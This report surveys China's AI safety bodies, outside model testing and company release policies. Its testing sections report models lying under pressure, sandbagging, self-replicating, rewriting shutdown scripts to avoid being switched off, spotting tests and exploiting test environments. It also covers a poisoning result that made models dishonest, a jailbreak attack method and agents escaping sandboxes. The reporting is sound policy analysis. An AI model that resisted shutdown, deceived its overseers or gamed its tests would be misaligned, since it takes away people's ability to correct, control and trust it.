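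Beijing-AISI is not a member of CnAISDA. The two are easy to confuse because Zeng and Wei both appear on CnAISDA's website, and Zeng's institute at the academy is a founding member. Zeng also announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed the United Nations a slide about a network with almost the same name as the future CnAISDA, and presented that network as roughly equivalent to an AISI. For a few months it was reasonable to think that Zeng would run the national body, but it ended up at Tsinghua.

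Unlike CnAISDA, Beijing-AISI publishes research. One paper describes a defence against jailbreaks that adjusts about 5% of a model's internal state as it answers, so an operator can make the model more cautious or more helpful without retraining it. The researchers tested the defence on nine models against ten kinds of attack, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper in 2025. They also developed an attack that gives a model such a tedious decoding task that its safety training fails to take effect. A third paper, whose use in safety is less obvious, reports that language models, like people, perform best under moderate stress.

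The institute says it is building a system for testing AI ethics and safety, along with "Safe AI Foundational Models". Singer and colleagues say only that it "appears" to test Chinese models. Its partners include teams from Peking University, Tsinghua and CAICT, and companies such as RealAI. It hosted a meeting with the British AISI in October 2024, when China had no national counterpart.

Beijing has more than one such organisation. Zeng is also the founding director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). The academy's Institute of Automation leads that laboratory with two Beijing universities. The city gained a Data & AI Security Testing Center in March 2026. Shanghai's local institute, which has attracted much less notice, was founded in July 2024 as a joint project of Shanghai AI Lab's governance centre and a city body that certifies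 information security.

### The 2024 search for counterparts

Before CnAISDA existed, foreign institutes had to work out for themselves whom to talk to in China. To help them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* in October 2024. The paper uses public sources to identify government-linked bodies that did the same work as the British and American institutes, and recommends five, most of which have proved to be good choices.

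They recommended CAICT for discussions of testing. It was a safe choice, and CAICT opened another round of safety assessments in 2026. Companies volunteer for these assessments, so CAICT can tell foreigners a lot about how Chinese testing works but perhaps less about models whose developers don't take part.

They chose Shanghai AI Lab for research, testing and international cooperation, although they found few examples of such cooperation. It now looks like the best of the five. In July 2025 the lab published risk tests of 18 Chinese and foreign models, using software that the British AISI had written. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that both the risks and the methods had moved closer to those in British and American work.

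They chose TC260 for standards and advised approaching the individuals there who worked on AI safety, because the committee covers so much else. That has become easier since TC260 formed its AI safety group. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Foreigners still have reason to read the final texts closely, because an early draft of TC260's testing standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI and biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out.

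I-AIIG, their choice for international cooperation, later helped launch CnAISDA and co-hosted its 2026 meeting. BAAI, their other choice for cooperation, has fared worst. In March 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from supplying it with technology. Ordinary conversation remains legal, but it is unclear how much technical discussion is allowed, so a cautious American institute would probably stay away. The listing matters less to other countries. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on trying to make models misbehave.

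Elmgren and Guest also foresaw that China might combine existing bodies into a consortium. Three of the five bodies they chose became founding members of CnAISDA, a fourth, I-AIIG, is included through Tsinghua, and the fifth, TC260, is not a member.

### A working equivalent or a diplomatic front?

The table sets the four organisations most often described as China's AISI against the four jobs.

| | Tests models | Does research | Helps write standards | Represents China abroad |
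|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Only through its members | Only through its members | Promotes them | Yes, its main job |
| Beijing-AISI | Apparently | Yes | No clear role | No, but has its own foreign contacts |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yes | Yes, widely | Yes, its director chairs TC260's AI safety group | As a member of CnAISDA |
| CAICT | Yes, for companies that register | Yes | Yes, Wei Kai is a vice-chair of the same group | As a member of CnAISDA |

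The table supports the case that China has a working equivalent, because CnAISDA's members together do all four jobs. Their tests cover some of the same dangers as Britain's. An official has confirmed the government's support, and people from foreign governments attend CnAISDA's meetings. France and Canada also rely on existing organisations, so it would be unfair to object to a network only in China's case.

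But this case relies on work that CnAISDA's members would have done anyway. Shanghai AI Lab wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, which isn't a member, and CAICT was testing models long before the Paris launch. A test that two members ran together because of the network, or a common method that all of them adopted, would be evidence that it adds something within China, but there is no known example of either.

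Those who see the organization as a diplomatic front can point to its lack of staff and budget, and to a website that most Chinese people would struggle to read. Party leaders called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected a testing institute to follow, but the result was a platform for talking to foreigners. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a place in global discussions, although they believe the experts who built it are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

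CnAISDA can still be useful as a diplomatic body because it gives foreign institutes a point of contact. Before it existed, they risked spending time on Chinese partners with little influence. The evidence on its resources is more than a year old, so it may have hired people since.

The difference would matter most before a dangerous release. Suppose a Chinese company trains an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, but the filing checks focus mainly on content. CAICT could test the model if the company registered. Shanghai AI Lab could download and test it after release, but by then nobody could recall the copies. CnAISDA has no known testers. British testers also depend on companies' cooperation, but their job includes asking for early access, and no organisation in China is known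 to have that role for this kind of risk.

On this evidence, CnAISDA is a diplomatic body, and Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT together are the closest thing China has to a working AISI. The government does not seem to consider the domestic work finished. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

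## What do tests by outside groups show about AI models?

Outside testers supply much of the public evidence on the safety of Chinese AI models, because developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases, according to a count reported by China Economic Review. Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and CAICT all test other organisations' models. They have found that dangerous abilities are growing quickly and that some developers' safeguards are far better than others'. When Shanghai AI Lab rated 18 leading models in July 2025, none had crossed a red line, but developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones.

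### Red lines, yellow lines and what to do at each

In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. It sorts risks by their source. According to AI45Lab's website for the framework, misuse comes from malicious people, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Loss of control can also be "passive", when people gradually stop overseeing a system that never resisted them. Accidents come from mistakes by operators or models in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when institutions don't fit the technology society has adopted.

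A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it, so it serves as an early warning. To set these lines, an assessor asks where people will use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

A hypothetical model might be able to correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. The red line might be the release of a pathogen that kills thousands of people, and the yellow line a novice getting past a step that used to require an expert. If the developer offers the model only to vetted hospitals, through a service it monitors, the novice will struggle to get access. Publishing the model's parameters would make the scenario much more likely, even though the model's abilities would stay the same.

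The lines divide models into three zones, each with instructions for the developer:

- Green: release the model as usual, and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: strengthen the safeguards and restrict who can use the model and how.
- Red: suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has come down far enough.

This structure is sensible because it ties the restrictions to the danger and takes account of how people will use the model. But no test can show directly that a model has crossed a red line, since the line is an outcome in the world. Someone has to judge what test score would mean that outcome is likely. A company also can't restrict the use of an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a yellow-zone rating is only useful for these models if it comes before release.

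### The July 2025 ratings

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the method to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. Thirteen of the 18 were free to download.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Zone |
|---|---|---|
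| Cyberattacks | Finding hidden text on a protected server; carrying out an attack without human help | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusing to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
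| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goals while pursuing others | All green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud together | No zone |

The models that reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. This is worrying because most leading models now work this way. The lab did not assign a zone for collusion because the danger depends on how many agents interact and where, so rating one model's abilities would miss most of it.

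Some of the ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The test for uncontrolled AI research measured whether a model would hide its goals, so a green rating is little evidence about whether the model could speed up AI research. In biology and chemistry, the lab said only that a yellow rating was possible, and that it would need to study in detail how an attack might unfold before claiming more. A cautious developer would apply the yellow-zone controls in the meantime, but the lab can't require this because the framework is voluntary.

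If most models belong in the yellow zone for persuasion, developers should be restricting access to most models, including many that anyone can already download. Either the yellow-zone threshold is too low or developers usually release models with too few restrictions, and the ratings alone are not enough to determine which. The lab also found that safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

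In February 2026 the lab updated the work with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. This time the Chinese models came from six companies, including Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent, but none came from DeepSeek. The foreign models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The update repeats or extends the tests in five areas but has no new work on biology, chemistry or collusion. Its overview of the tests also drops the column of zones, so readers can't easily see whether any risk has moved from green to yellow.

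In one experiment described in the update, Liu and colleagues found that further training on data with 1% to 5% flawed examples was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. Companies train on datasets too large for anyone to read in full, so this small a share of flawed examples could go unnoticed. The update also covers hacking exercises, in which the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed at ones that needed long planning. They tended to succeed at the first try or not at all, because they were poor at working out what had gone wrong.

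The lab also tested remedies. One training method reduced the shift in opinion during persuasion tests by up to 62% without harming general abilities. Agents picked up unsafe shortcuts as they built up their own memories and tools, and telling them to be careful gave only superficial protection. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interacting with other agents did not seem to make the lab's test agents less safe.

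These results are already becoming outdated. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly fivefold between the July 2025 ratings and December 2026.

### How test scores become a risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to show how models change over time, whereas Shanghai AI Lab's reports describe them at one moment. The platform began with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, a summary of its first report. It initially covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and Concordia has since added manipulation.

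In each area, a model receives a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how safely it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, most of them written by other researchers. Cyberattack tests, for example, range from multiple-choice questions about hacking to finding and exploiting flaws in software. A Risk Index combines the two scores, so a very capable model with poor safeguards ranks as the most dangerous.

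Concordia's calculation may be more elaborate, but a simple formula shows how such an index behaves. With capability C and safety S each scored out of 100, let the risk be

R = C × (100 − S) / 100.

A made-up model with a capability score of 70 and a safety score of 80 has a risk of 70 × (100 − 80) / 100 = 14. If its safety score rises to 90, the risk halves to 7. If its capability score rises to 90 instead, the risk rises to 18. Under this formula, a developer can keep risk constant as capability grows only by improving safeguards.

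The safety score depends on how much weight each test gets. The first report used two benchmarks of whether models refuse harmful biology questions, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio, and models did much worse on the second. If the made-up model refuses 85% of the questions in SciKnowEval and 30% in SOSBench-Bio, equal weights give it a safety score of 57.5 and a risk of about 30. Giving SciKnowEval three times the weight of SOSBench-Bio lowers the risk to about 20, and doing the reverse raises it to about 39. A ranking of developers could therefore change because of the choice of weights, which has no obviously correct answer.

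The formula can also give the same risk score to open-weight models that would pose different risks without their safeguards. A model that scores 90 for capability and 70 for safety has a risk score of 27, as does one that scores 45 and 40. If someone downloaded both and removed all their safeguards, the first would have a risk score of 90 and the second 45. For a model that anyone can modify, the capability score is therefore often a better guide to the worst case than the risk score.

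The platform partly solves the problem of combining capability and safety by identifying what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Finding this set doesn't require deciding how many points of safety make up for a point of capability, but it does require choosing and weighting the tests behind each score. The Carnegie Endowment observes that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere, including in China, and Concordia can't solve that by itself.

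### Results from late 2025 to July 2026

The first report, published in late 2025, found that the highest Risk Index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure records the highest index reached so far, it can never fall, and one careless developer can push it up while every other developer improves. It is a reasonable way to track the worst available model, which an attacker would choose, but a poor guide to the typical model.

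Cyberattack ability grew especially fast. The top score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and the top score on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 25 to 40. On WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, it rose from 68.9 to 88.0. That is an increase of 28%, or 43% if measured from the score of about 25 that guessing would earn on a test with four options per question. Percentage changes in an index built on such scores are therefore only rough measures.

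In biology, four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and two beat them at planning how to clone DNA. The best model scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, compared with 79 for people. These are written tests, and a person who gets good advice can still fail in the lab. But most models had weak safeguards, as the table shows.

| Test | What it measures | Scored above 80 | At the low end |
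|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models | 35% scored below 50 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% | 35% scored below 20 |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% | 25% scored below 40 |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models | 30% scored below 50 |

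Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. The honesty results matter for loss of control because a dishonest model could mislead people about what it has done or can do. They are only indirect evidence, though, since a model can lie about a fact without being inclined to resist its operators.

Concordia next highlighted results in May 2026, in its report on the first quarter of the year. Safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Commercial incentives probably explain some of the difference. A company whose chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent faces an immediate scandal, and it can train the model to refuse. Dishonesty and resistance to shutdown are harder to fix and rarely embarrass a company in public.

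Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026 and reported the following month that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These increases are far larger than the 17% to 50% in the first report. Greater capability is unlikely to be the only cause. Under the formula above, a model that already scores 60 for capability cannot double its risk unless its safety score falls, because no score can exceed 100. If capability rises from 60 to 80 while safety falls from 80 to 40, risk rises from 12 to 48. New tests or a new scale could also produce a jump, so results from the two versions can be safely compared only where both used the same tests.

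The index's threshold is a point on a scale of test scores, whereas a red line in the framework is an unacceptable outcome that calls for a halt. A model can therefore cross the threshold without anyone having shown that it is in the red zone. The August result is a strong reason to examine the models concerned, but it doesn't mean that a catastrophe has become several times more likely.

### Chinese and foreign models

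The safest models in the first monitoring report were American, but so was the model whose loss-of-control risk rose most sharply, xAI's Grok. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area, and they were the only two families whose scores for resisting jailbreaks stayed above 80. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry early in the year, but their risk in those areas then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models had a steep rise in biology risk.

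Whether a model was open-weight explained even less of the variation in scores. Open-weight and proprietary models scored similarly on both capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. These scores describe the models as their developers released them, before anyone has tried to remove the safeguards. The similar safety scores are therefore less reassuring than they might seem for open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese models.

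More recent American results also show large differences between companies. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security start-up Gray Swan, a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Gray Swan writes its own questions and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. The benchmarks in Concordia's first report are public, so a developer could train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them from the internet without noticing. This could inflate both capability and safety scores. However, outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good. A mixture would be better than either, with public tests that everyone can inspect and private ones to catch models that have learned the answers.

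### DeepSeek pays for a test

DeepSeek commissioned the most detailed comparison of a Chinese model with its rivals. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares that model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models (Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or veto the findings. They agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results.

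These are good terms, and naming the client is an improvement on Concordia's 2024 statement, but some conflicts of interest remain. Concordia also ranks DeepSeek against its competitors on the monitoring platform, and presumably wants the company to pay for another assessment. The findings do at least include several that a developer would rather not publish.

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. A year earlier, even the best model in the monitoring report scored below the human baseline on sequences. DeepSeek's model was worse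 at covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot. It more often avoided persuading people on harmful topics than its predecessor did, but less often than the other models.

Its safeguards did badly against determined attackers. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails, which are extra protections around the model, recovered 18 to 47 points, with the largest gains in biology. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But people who download the model can run it without guardrails, and misuse tests most need to consider those people.

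The model also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these results because the model often recognised that it was being tested, especially on benchmarks about shutdown and about agents acting against their operators. This could bias the results either way, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual or might treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. Concordia also found the model searching for answers directly or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

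Concordia published its findings too late to influence the release of the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek usually puts release dates in its model names, so this one probably came out on 13 August 2026, more than three months earlier. By the time Concordia published, Gray Swan had listed results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than the one in the comparison. The findings can still help DeepSeek with its next model and help businesses decide what protections to add to this one.

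Concordia also worked through an API, sending the model prompts and reading its responses. It could not see what happened inside the model, retrain it as an attacker with the parameters could, or see how DeepSeek uses its own models internally. METR, an American non-profit that tests models, had more access for its *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge. Prompting a public model could not have supported that conclusion, because much of the evidence concerned how the companies use and monitor their agents.

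### CAICT's certificates

CAICT tests more kinds of AI product than Concordia does, but it is part of the industry ministry, whose job includes promoting the companies CAICT assesses. Its 2026 safety assessments cover coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to build models, among other things. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It recruits companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Companies that expect to fail needn't register, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is.

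CAICT's 2025 assessment covered 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

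These numbers are more specific than those most developers publish about themselves. But CAICT reports most of its results without naming the model, which protects the companies and makes the findings much less useful to customers. A bank choosing between two coding models can learn that some Chinese models are risky, but often not which ones. Some figures also lack context. CAICT says that attacks produced a 200% rise in harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model, tripling the rate. That would be a modest problem if the rate rose from 1% to 3%, but a severe one if it rose from 20% to 60%.

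CAICT's priorities also differ from Concordia's. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. CAICT and Ant Group jointly tested the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model for sensitive content and found it in 6% of cases, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab would more likely check a model's reasoning for signs that it was planning to deceive someone.

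None of the three organisations can make a company fix the problems they find. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia can publish a bad result, and CAICT can presumably withhold a certificate, but the company may still keep the model on the market. Regulators could change this by making the tests a condition of release. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that regulators have begun work on their own safety benchmark. It addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact), but a model could do well on both and still rewrite its own shutdown script.

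## What have Chinese AI companies promised, and can anyone check?

China's leading AI companies have promised to test their models for severe risks and to be open about how they manage those risks. For a long time they published little evidence that they were doing so. Between September and early December 2026, several disclosed tests, limits or release rules. Outsiders can check some of these claims because many of the companies let anyone download their models.

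### The Seoul and domestic commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was the only one from mainland China, though the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments launched by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). According to Concordia AI, these companies included the three that signed the Seoul commitments, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek.

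| | Seoul | Domestic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life | Test rigorously, including by red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) |
| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Identify and reduce risks, with less emphasis on thresholds |
| If safeguards fail | Don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below the threshold | No matching promise among the six main pledges |
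| Organisation | Assign responsibility and resources | Give resources to a dedicated safety team |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |

The domestic text also covers the security of data, software and hardware, and research on the safety of agents and robots. The Carnegie Endowment found the two texts strongly similar, but the difference over thresholds matters. If a company has said at what point it will stop, outsiders can tell if it carries on past that point, but it is hard to prove that a company has failed to "increase transparency".

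Neither the Seoul commitments nor the domestic ones have penalties. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a safety framework by the Paris deadline, and none appears to have done so since. The domestic commitments had more follow-up. CAICT, which leads the alliance, asked signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025 so that it could compile good practices, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. This may have helped the companies learn from each other, but a list of good practices doesn't let the public check whether a particular company kept its word.

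### What companies published and what others reported

In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly tested its systems for frontier risks. The scope and date of the tests were unknown, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. DeepSeek did publish a general account of how it trains its models that year. In it, the company described its data filtering and warned about hallucination and abuse, according to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*.

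Sarah Sun, who runs a Singaporean non-profit called AI Governance Exchange, told DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Chinese companies have tended to worry that such reports would damage confidence in them, especially when the authorities are already watching for threats from AI.

Zhipu held security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Concordia AI also covered the staged release that September. Staging can give a developer time to see how people misuse a model before taking a step it can't reverse. How much this process helps depends on what the reviews tested and what result would have stopped the release, and Thorbecke's brief account covers neither.

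Moonshot gave more detail in October, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of Kimi's hacking ability without reversing it. The company said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which would still allow it to release a model nearly as good at hacking as the best one available.

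Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data used to train its Hy4 model, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). On 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. System cards describe a model's tests and limits. The card ran to 81 pages and included outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company.

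In December, MiniMax said that its M4 model could break published encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and could combine software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response. It also restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Outside testers can try to find out whether the public version really lacks those abilities, but they can't easily check who receives the other version.

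The evidence on ByteDance comes from outside the company. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level unit led by Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The unit reportedly grew out of a data team, and its listed tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. None of these involves testing for loss of control, though good data work can make a model safer. The safety department that Concordia's newsletter covered in October may be the same unit.

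### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". It is probably the closest any Chinese developer has come to the kind of framework that the Seoul signatories promised, although DeepSeek was not one of them. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will approve online services and open-weight releases separately. In each of the four areas, it will compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones, then put it in one of three tiers:

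- L1: weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- L2: at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse the model against its red lines, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails and consider a phased release. Its ethics committee must also approve publication.
- L3: level with the leading closed models or ahead of them. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and the committee approves.

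Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek's own staff will therefore decide whether to publish its models, though the company requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them.

The tiers depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the leading closed model scores 85. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it is no less dangerous. This makes some sense because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download a better one. But if every developer followed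 the same rule, one careless release would loosen the limits for all of them.

The tiers also sort models by what they can do, which is only part of the risk. DeepSeek acknowledges this and distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes rewrote its own shutdown scripts, but it would probably still count as L1 because it trailed the best open-weight models in every area of the test that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would test such a model without guardrails before publishing the weights, but the result would not automatically send the decision to the ethics committee.

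### Why open weights make safeguards harder to keep

When people use a model on the developer's website, the developer can filter requests, close abusers' accounts and fix safeguards that fail. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Anyone running a copy can leave out guardrails like those that protected V4 Pro in Concordia's test, and can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

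Moonshot left dangerous material out of its training data. This safeguard should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, though a determined attacker could still train the model on that material. It also makes the model less useful to people who defend networks, since they need many of the same skills as attackers.

Chinese developers argue that open weights help defenders too. DeepSeek says that security teams can run a downloaded model on their own systems, and that researchers can inspect how it behaves and build safety tools for it. Moonshot adds that open-weight models can help organisations secure older software that receives little attention. This benefit is real but slow to arrive. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a hospital with old software has to find people to run the model and then fix every such flaw.

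The argument that open weights allow scrutiny is stronger, because university groups can study a model's internal workings without its developer's permission. Thorbecke cites a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found early building blocks of losing human control. But this scrutiny usually comes after release.

Others care most about who will control advanced AI. In a widely shared blog post in September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu described a future in which a few technology companies hold most resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and that he said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. Comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu's argument is about power,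 so evidence that open weights make misuse easier doesn't refute it, but the argument also doesn't show that the misuse would be tolerable.

Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that companies were setting stricter thresholds for releasing their most advanced systems but were not abandoning open source.

The government has its own reasons to favour open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power. But they think Beijing is moving towards tiered rules, under which basic models would be released freely, frontier models would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China. MiniMax's plan to keep some of M4's abilities for domestic institutions would fit such a system.

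Sources disagree about how soon China might restrict open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and asks what might change their minds. In July, policy analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that regulation might be about to change. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), leaders of Chinese AI companies told visitors to the World AI Conference that month that the government wasn't pressuring them to close their models, and that Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed was a business one.

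### What gives companies a reason to act

Content rules give companies the clearest reason to act, because regulators can block or suspend a service that breaks them. Companies also help write the detailed requirements. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the drafters of a safety standard for generative AI. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found that such standards increasingly include political requirements.

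In early December 2026, no Chinese rule appeared to require a model to pass a test for frontier risks before release. Official bodies were giving these risks more attention, however. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, but its safety assessments are voluntary. Version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework, which covers loss of control, is also voluntary. Draft export controls published in October would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. They would apply only to exports, and Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could eventually require testing before release.

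Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers treat safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people they met argued that American chip controls made this worse, because companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. This argument suits companies that want more chips, and they could just as easily use extra chips to train a bigger model. But frontier testing does use computing power, and a company with too little will probably spend it on products first.

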